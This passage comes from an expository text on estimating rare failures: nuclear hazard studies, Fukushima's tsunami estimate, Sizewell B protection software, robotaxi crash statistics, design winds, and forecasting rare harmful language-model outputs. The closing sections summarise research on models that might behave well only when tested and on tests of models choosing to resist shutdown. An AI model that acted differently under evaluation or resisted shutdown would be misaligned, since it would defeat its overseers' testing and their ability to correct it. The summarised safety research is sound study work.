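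Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in the same year that a decision-maker needs the mean, because it includes every possibility in proportion to its weight. A percentile does not reflect how bad the results above it are. If Model B predicted a 50% chance instead of 25%, the mean in the small tree would nearly double, but the median would not change.

The reply is convincing about what a decision requires, since an owner has to act on some overall probability. Evaluators can also treat a weight as their degree of belief that a model is the best one to rely on, but this does not make the weights accurate. An owner who sees only the mean cannot tell that it depends mostly on Model B. Budnitz and colleagues had already allowed the integrator to represent the community's views less rigidly where experts found fixed numerical weights artificial.

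### When to revise a hazard study

The NRC describes a hazard study as a snapshot of what people knew when they made it. To decide whether it is still valid, analysts carry out a new Level 1 study and compare the two. They consider six possible reasons for an update:

- New data, models or methods have appeared.
- These change the inputs to the calculation.
- The mean hazard changes.
- The technical reasons for the result change, even if the number does not.
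- The new hazard is high compared with what the plant was designed for.
- The resulting risk exceeds a safety target.

Under the fourth reason, an undercutting defeater is enough to reopen a study. If new research discredits a ground-motion model, the owner cannot dismiss the problem just because a replacement model gives the same answer. Depending on the comparison, the owner may replace the whole study, revise part of it, adapt a regional study to the site, correct a clerical error or leave the study unchanged. The NRC sets no numerical threshold for a significant change, so deciding whether a change is significant also requires judgement. DOE requires a review of its sites at least every ten years. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked every operating American plant to reassess its earthquake hazard.

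### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres above the local reference sea level, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at the nearby port of Onahama in 1960. TEPCO built the first four reactors on ground 10 metres above the reference level, with their seawater pumps at 4 metres.

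In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights that simulated the largest known earthquakes along each stretch of coast and varied the details of the faults. After applying it, TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and modified the pumps. The method relied on the historical record, which contained no great tsunami earthquake directly off Fukushima.

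In July of the same year, however, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion saw no reason to rule out a large tsunami earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench. Three had struck somewhere along the trench in about 400 years, which implies about a 20% chance of another in the next 30 years. Because one such earthquake would break only about a quarter of the trench, the chance for a particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, was about 6%.

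TEPCO's staff tested this possibility in 2008, while reassessing the plant under new seismic guidelines. They took a model of the 1896 earthquake, which had devastated the coast further north, and moved it south to the trench off Fukushima. The calculated flood reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

The staff presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. A seawall would have taken about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before TEPCO committed to any protection. TEPCO regarded the 15.7-metre figure as a trial calculation because specialists had not agreed on a source for such a tsunami off Fukushima. It gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

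Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water around the first four reactors reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres above the reference level. The flooding disabled emergency generators and electrical switchgear together, and three cores melted.

TEPCO had some grounds for doubting the 2008 figure, and consulting specialists was a sensible response to disagreement. But if TEPCO had used a logic tree, it could not have set the figure aside while it consulted them. A 6% chance in 30 years is roughly 1 in 500 per year. Even with a weight of only 0.1 on the government researchers' view, the estimated frequency of a large tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would have been about 1 in 5,000 per year. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the site, but flooding was too likely to ignore at a plant whose safety systems could all fail in one flood.

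TEPCO also had cheaper options than a seawall, such as watertight doors or a backup generator on higher ground. At the Tokai Daini plant, further down the coast, the owner had raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 metres in response to a new local tsunami estimate. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished section of the wall and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

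The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi accident was "manmade" and that TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. It found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In a 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised TEPCO for taking no interim precautions after its tsunami estimates rose, and the regulator for not requiring prompt action.

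Japan's Supreme Court was more cautious about what the 2008 calculation proved, and in 2022 it ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The calculation had assumed a much smaller earthquake than the real one and predicted the worst flooding from the south, but the 2011 tsunami also came from the east. The majority thought a seawall designed from the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that the state should also have required watertight protection for the buildings. The dissent is more persuasive on that point, because sealed generator rooms would have depended much less than a seawall on predicting the wave's direction.

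## Test records without failures: Sizewell B and driverless cars

Engineers can rehearse a reactor shutdown, though not a great tsunami. They connect the plant's protection system to a simulator, feed it thousands of simulated emergencies and check its response to each one. If the system never fails, they still have to decide how low a failure probability the test results justify.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

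Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. It survives n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The record is strong evidence against a failure probability of p if a system that bad would have had little chance of producing it. Setting that chance at 1% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

for small p. To be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, testers therefore need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For 1 in 10,000 they need about 46,000. At 95% confidence, the 4.6 falls to 3.0.

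Strictly, this 99% describes the test, and it becomes a degree of belief only when someone states what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, assume beforehand that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gives 4,602 demands, compared with 4,603 from the formula, so the two readings hardly differ in this case.

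If the system fails during the test, a regulator will insist that the owner repair the fault. Restarting the test with another 4,600 demands after each repair would eventually let a bad system pass, given enough attempts. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the failure against the system even after the repair. Their rule requires 5,635 further failure-free demands after a failure on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 after a failure on the 4,602nd. The rule makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a new fault.

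The formula also assumes that each kind of demand is as common in the tests as in real use. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator can produce realistic emergencies in the wrong proportions. If 1 real demand in 100 involves a kind of fault that the testers never simulate, and the system always fails on it, the system could pass 46,000 tests and still fail on 1 real demand in 100. The assumption would also not hold for a system that could distinguish tests from real use. Testers must also recognise every failure, which is hard if the correct response is complicated.

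### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The formula gives 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 525,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

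*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, reached the same conclusion. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

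Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to predict a program's reliability from how much each repair has improved it. In an earlier NASA experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

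The other way is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Longer tests can't justify assuming independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who then assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 300.

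According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system should, after seeing it run for t hours without a failure, give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Someone who wants to believe, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the system will run for a million hours without a failure must practically have believed it before the test.

Such a belief might come from the developer's record. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is 1 in 12, but for most software methods nobody had counted the successes.

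Yet airliners that depend on software have flown very safely, and Littlewood accepts that their records show the engineers who approved them were right. He also mentions Ariane 5, the European rocket lost on its first flight in 1996, whose engineers were no less competent. Some defenders of aviation practice concluded that if nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, regulators should certify software on good working methods and leave probability out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that this hides the uncertainty instead of removing it. If the evidence supports only limited confidence before a system enters service, the people deciding whether to accept the risk should know that.

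They also deny having set a numerical limit for all software. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests practical, so the main doubt is now more often whether the test equipment can be trusted.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England, was Britain's first reactor to rely on software for emergency shutdown. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code running in four parallel channels, any two of which can trigger an action. A much simpler, hard-wired secondary system backs it up. According to Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones.

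The designers first sought a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands for the primary system. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister explained that the nuclear inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. The British Computer Society was uneasy enough to publish an open letter suggesting further reassurances. The inspectorate replied that it was already dealing with the safety issues in the letter (Hansard, 1993).

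For the independent assessment, analysts used a set of tools called MALPAS to examine the finished code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work. Littlewood calls it the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but some of the more complex code could not be analysed. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) reports plans for dynamic tests in 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The testing before licensing was intensive, but it did not reproduce the mix of demands expected in service, so the 4.6/p formula could not be applied to its results.

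The experts could not agree that all this supported 1 in 10,000. The plant's safety analysts then reviewed the wider safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the reactor on that basis.

At Sizewell, the analysts had evidence from outside the disputed software to support relaxing the requirement that the system had failed to meet, because the secondary system offered protection that the original allocation had not fully used. Without that evidence, the change would look suspiciously like the raised review levels at Nicoll Highway. Bishop and colleagues observe, however, that nobody stated how sure the assessors were of 1 in 1,000, or how sure the regulator needed them to be. At one stage the assessors seem to have taken the doubtful shortcut described in the first section, treating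 1 in 1,000 as true because they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000.

Direct evidence came later. Littlewood and Wright describe a case that matches Sizewell B, though they don't name the reactor. The utility volunteered for a statistical test, separate from licensing, in which the protection system had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues report that tests after licensing supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. Littlewood seems to say in a 2000 paper that the testers ran 46,000 demands, which would have supported the original target too. The figure of 5,000 fits the published claim of 1 in 1,000 better.

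The secondary system allowed a different kind of argument, because it was simple enough that it might contain no design faults at all. Littlewood suggests making the harsh assumption that if it does contain a fault, it fails on exactly the demands that defeat the primary system. Then

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary has a fault)

If the primary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the secondary has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, multiplying the two gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that both fail on a given demand. This requires only that a fault in the secondary be unrelated to failures of the primary, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently. The result still falls well short of the 1 in 10 million that Sizewell B needed from its protection system as a whole, according to the 2011 article by Littlewood and Strigini. Reaching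 that figure this way would require the chance of a fault in the secondary to be 1 in 10,000, and it's difficult to see what evidence could justify such confidence.

In *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations recommended that safety cases not require more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate, and described the demonstrable levels as "quite modest". British nuclear regulators later treated 1 in 10,000 as the best figure that a licensee could justify for a computer-based safety system.

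### Combining a prior belief with a clean record

The assessors at Sizewell B knew much more about the software than they could have learned from a test record. In principle, they could have used Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with later test results. But the theorem requires a complete prior distribution, which describes how strongly the assessor believes in every possible failure probability, and few experts can supply one. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Bishop and colleagues developed it, the assessor supplies a single belief, and the method then finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

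Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any tests, that a system fails on no more than 5 demands in 10,000. Let y be that limit, 0.0005, and x the remaining doubt, 0.1. In the worst case, the whole 90% sits exactly at y, because the assessor has promised nothing better. The other 10% sits at some higher failure probability, z. Before testing, the worst possible z is 1, which produces the bound x + y − xy from the first section. After n successes, the worst z is low enough for such a system to have survived the tests, yet high enough to make a later failure likely. For 100 successes it is about 1 in 90. The chance of failure on the next demand is at most

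[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

for whichever z makes the result largest.

The method can also use a belief that the system might be fault-free. The table shows the worst-case failure probability for this assessor when the total confidence stays at 90% but different amounts of it are assigned to the system being fault-free.

| Demands without failure | No belief in perfection, per 10,000 | 10% belief in perfection, per 10,000 | 50% belief in perfection, per 10,000 |
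|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 | 1,004 | 1,002 |
| 10 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The first hundred tests remove most of the penalty for doubt. But without some belief that the system is perfect, the bound stays at or above 5 in 10,000 however many tests the system passes. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to defend a chance of perfection than a tiny failure probability for a program they know to be imperfect. A simple design and a formal check of its logic could support such a belief, so this approach suits Sizewell B's hard-wired backup better than the software. The assessor must also form the prior belief without using the same test results, or those results will count twice.

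The bound applies only to the next demand. An owner who wants to know the chance that the system will survive a year's demands must find the worst distribution for that question separately.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this kind of inference to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft without testing it for 100,000 years. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without a failure give good reason to expect another 10n without one. In the first year of service, when only a few aircraft are flying, the regulator might need confidence for 100,000 hours, which requires 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. If that year's flights are also free of failures, they justify confidence in the larger fleet the next year.

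Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises this approach when developers rely on tests and accumulating experience alone. He also points out that early users carry more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the second point but consider the approach ethical if the initial risk is tolerable. Their argument depends on confidence from understanding the design. They think nobody can yet examine a machine-learning system closely enough to have that confidence, so developers of driverless cars have less evidence to add to a test record without failures.

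### Driverless cars and the human baseline

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' true fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need about 400 years.

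Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. With 2,500 cars, about as many as the American robotaxi company Waymo had in late 2025, the same schedule would produce 275 million miles in six months. It is harder to establish that all those miles are evidence about the same system, because developers keep updating the software. For safety-critical programs, Littlewood recommends conservatively treating a repaired version as new and counting only its own failure-free running. A robotaxi company that did this would discard most of its record. If it pools the miles from all versions instead, it has to assume that recent versions are at least as safe as older ones.

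In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes between vehicles that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). For intersection crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%). The cars also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the researchers found no type of crash that was significantly more common.

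These results are strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have been involved in fewer than one fatality, on average, over 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would prove little. With numbers this small, one event that the driverless car could not have prevented can also greatly change the comparison. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

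The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers and crashes the researchers compare against. Companies must report even minor collisions to the US road safety agency, but people often don't report theirs to the police. The agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, an 80% reduction would become 71%. The exact correction is debatable, but it is too small to explain reductions as large as Waymo's.

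Location could bias the comparison in either direction. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing a city taxi with the national average would make it look worse than it is. Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Even within one city, a robotaxi that spends most of its time downtown faces more hazards than an average local driver.

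Koopman and other critics also object to the average driver as a standard, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and very inexperienced drivers, and many old cars without modern safety equipment. The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace a cross-section of its traffic should compare them with that cross-section. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car needs a stricter baseline, because comparison with the average makes the robotaxi look better than it should.

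Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The expected numbers for human drivers over the same distance were 78 and 26. Claims don't depend on police reports, and Swiss Re had a very large set of human claims for comparison. But Waymo was a partner in both studies, so neither is fully independent.

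Being safer than the average driver may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be far too little. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he expected 320 caused by driverless cars to be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that driverless cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

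### Safety performance indicators

A low overall crash rate can hide a specific fault that has not yet hurt anyone. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, addresses this by requiring a safety case supported by safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a named claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer must address the problem, even if no crash has occurred. Koopman led the drafting of the standard.

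For example, a developer might claim that its cars lose track of a pedestrian for more than half a second in no more than 1 encounter per million. Over 10 million encounters, the fleet should record no more than about 10 such lapses. If it records 25, the claim is almost certainly false, since a fleet that met the claim would record that many less than once in 10,000 trials. Other indicators can test the assumptions behind an argument. If the developer tested its cars on the assumption that roadworks close a lane on 1 trip in 50, and the fleet meets them on 1 trip in 10, the discovery undercuts the test results.

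A case in Austin, Texas, shows why such measurements are useful. In the autumn of 2025 the school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times. No child was hurt, so a count of injuries would not have included these incidents, but they disproved any claim that the cars reliably stopped for school buses. Waymo updated its software, the district reported further violations, and in December the company announced a recall to correct the software again. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and a developer relying only on how its cars' software had interpreted the scene might have missed them.

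Aviation has long treated minor failures as warnings in a similar way. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the American regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. The benefit depends on developers acting on the warnings. A company loses it if it responds to cars crossing a threshold by raising the threshold, as the builders at Nicoll Highway did with theirs.

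## Extrapolating to rare events: design winds and language models

A test record like Sizewell B's shows only whether the system succeeded or failed on each demand, whereas a weather station measures how hard the wind blew even in years when nothing broke. Engineers use such measurements to estimate winds and floods larger than any on record. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have applied the same mathematics to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to forecast misbehaviour too rare to appear in testing.

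### The 50-year wind

The engineer takes the highest wind speed from each year and fits an extreme-value distribution, a curve that describes the largest of many values. Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution from the beam example.

The engineer then reads off the speed for a chosen return period. The 50-year wind is the speed that the strongest wind of any given year has a 1 in 50 chance of exceeding, and EN 1990 bases its characteristic wind loads on it. For a return period of T years, the Gumbel fit gives

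speed = mean − 0.78 × standard deviation × [0.577 + ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))]

Suppose the yearly maxima at a site average 25 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The term in square brackets is −3.32 for 50 years and −6.33 for 1,000 years, so the 50-year wind is about 33 m/s and the 1,000-year wind is about 40 m/s. Wind force rises with the square of speed, so the 1,000-year wind exerts about one and a half times as much force on a building as the 50-year wind.

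The name "50-year wind" misleads many people. A building that stands for 50 years has a 64% chance of being hit by at least one wind that strong, and about a 5% chance of being hit by a 1,000-year wind. LeMessurier calculated that a 16-year storm could bring down the Citicorp tower.

### What defeats the estimate

In 20 years of records at this site, the strongest wind would typically be about 32 m/s. The 1,000-year figure therefore depends on the shape of the curve at speeds nobody has measured there.

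A short record makes the fit uncertain. Twenty yearly maxima determine the standard deviation only to within about 0.7 m/s, and an error of that size changes the 1,000-year wind by about 3.5 m/s. The type of distribution matters too. Twenty values are too few to distinguish the fitted curve from a slightly longer-tailed one with the same mean and standard deviation. Both give a 50-year wind of 33 m/s, but the longer-tailed curve gives a 1,000-year wind of 44 m/s.

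A second type of storm is a worse problem. Suppose that ordinary winter gales produced every value in the record, but a hurricane also reaches the site once a century on average, and half of these hurricanes bring winds above 40 m/s. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no hurricane. The gales exceed 40 m/s about once in 1,000 years and the hurricanes once in 200, so the estimated 1,000-year wind has a true return period of about 170 years. The gale data fit the curve well, so no statistical check on them would reveal the mistake. An engineer who knows about the hurricanes can fit each type of storm separately and combine the results. Floods need the same treatment where both melting snow and tropical storms can cause them.

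The method also assumes that future years will resemble past ones. If a changing climate raises the average yearly maximum by 2 m/s, the old 50-year wind becomes a 22-year wind. Paving over land upstream can have a similar effect on river floods. A longer record would reduce the first problem but could worsen this one by adding more years from before the climate changed.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

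Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how a model would behave at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one.

A language model's output is partly random, so it might refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It corresponds to the wind speed because researchers can measure it even when the model has produced no unwanted behaviour. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the answer to appear.

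The main quantity that they extrapolated was the highest elicitation probability among n queries. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that the highest scores behave like the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. This amounts to assuming that

−ln(highest probability among n queries) ≈ c × n^(−k)

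where the fit determines the constants c and k.

In an invented example, 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in queries. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third each time:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
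|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The first two rows come from the test, and the last two are forecasts. A developer who saw only refusals in 1,000 tests would learn from the forecasts that some user will probably find a request that works once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a given elicitation probability, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be harmful. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

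### How accurate the forecasts were

Most experiments concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test set and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude.

The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can therefore expect a fairly good forecast most of the time and occasionally a useless one. The method does not yet attach an uncertainty range to its forecasts,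 so the developer cannot tell which forecasts are useless.

The Gumbel method did, however, outperform a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and the simpler method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The simpler method's forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold were wrong by a factor of several thousand on average, compared with about 6 for the Gumbel method. More test data made the simpler method's forecasts worse, because most of the added queries were harmless and provided little information about the worst ones.

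Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose an undesirable action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. When they averaged over groups of ten questions, neither method was clearly better. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

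These forecasts have weaknesses similar to those of the wind estimate. Each is based on only ten scores, so it depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. The test set may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. In one application, the forecasts were used to predict which of two models would find the more effective harmful query for a fixed budget. They were correct only 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. The forecasts in this application also tended to be too high, and by more the further they extrapolated.

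A new kind of attack would be like the hurricane, and users who adapt their requests would be like the changing climate. Jones and colleagues did not test either, because they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would also mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice the largest span they checked, though they think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Their reason for expecting a Gumbel tail is an analogy with how models improve during training. The method is better suited to the monitoring they also propose, in which a developer would update the forecast as real queries arrive.

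### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions, has a more fundamental objection to this kind of extrapolation. According to an ARC researcher's 2026 overview of its work, we can safely learn about nature from samples because nothing has optimised nature to look good to observers. Training does optimise a model to look good, and a model that behaves well in every test might have learned to do so only in tests. Its elicitation probabilities on test queries would then be no guide to its later behaviour. ARC therefore wants to estimate what a model will do from its internal structure, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones.

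Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the kind of reasoning that this would need. Someone who knows the probabilities of two events, but nothing about how they are related, should multiply them:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The resulting estimate is defeasible, and the estimator revises it when someone points out a connection. Reactor analysts had to revise their estimates in this way for common-cause failures.

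Their main example concerns prime numbers. A whole number x near one million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime, and so does x + 2. If the two events are presumed independent, both numbers are prime about 1 time in 191. But if x is prime it must be odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 95. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A prime x leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. The chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is therefore 1/2 instead of the usual 2/3, and the estimate falls to 1 in 127. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and every larger prime, it converges to about 1 in 145.

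The same starting point fails completely for x and x + 1, where the only pair of primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. It again gives 1 in 191, and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument cover only chance, and leave out the possibility that someone will find a reason to revise the argument. Ord and colleagues made much the same point about calculated risks of catastrophe.

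### What a good estimator should do

Mathematicians make these revisions by judgement. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate is at least zero, whatever other arguments it receives.
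- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- Unless an argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. Their best attempt sometimes produced probability estimates below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

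Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are in fact −1, the true sum is −1, and the correct proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present, as the author of a safety case does, can therefore mislead even a good estimator without saying anything false.

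### Estimates for neural networks

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them to get 1 in 10¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

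As with the reactor pumps, that gain depends on the events being independent. If a shared cause were behind just 1 in 10,000 occurrences of each event, the catastrophe would be about 100 million times more likely. As a safeguard, ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network's structure along with the network, which should reveal such a cause.

Without an explanation, the estimator must generalise very little from the inputs tested. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, but a simple structural argument suggests that its average output is 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. The estimator ARC has in mind would count only those 100 inputs and put the average very close to 0, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. So a clean test record would count for almost nothing by itself. This seems a poor way to judge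 a pump, but it makes more sense for a system that may behave differently when it detects a test.

By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that were competitive with sampling on several problems built from random ingredients, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It had also made progress on networks with one trained layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then reported a result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks made of successive layers of units, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The connections between units had random strengths, as they do before training.

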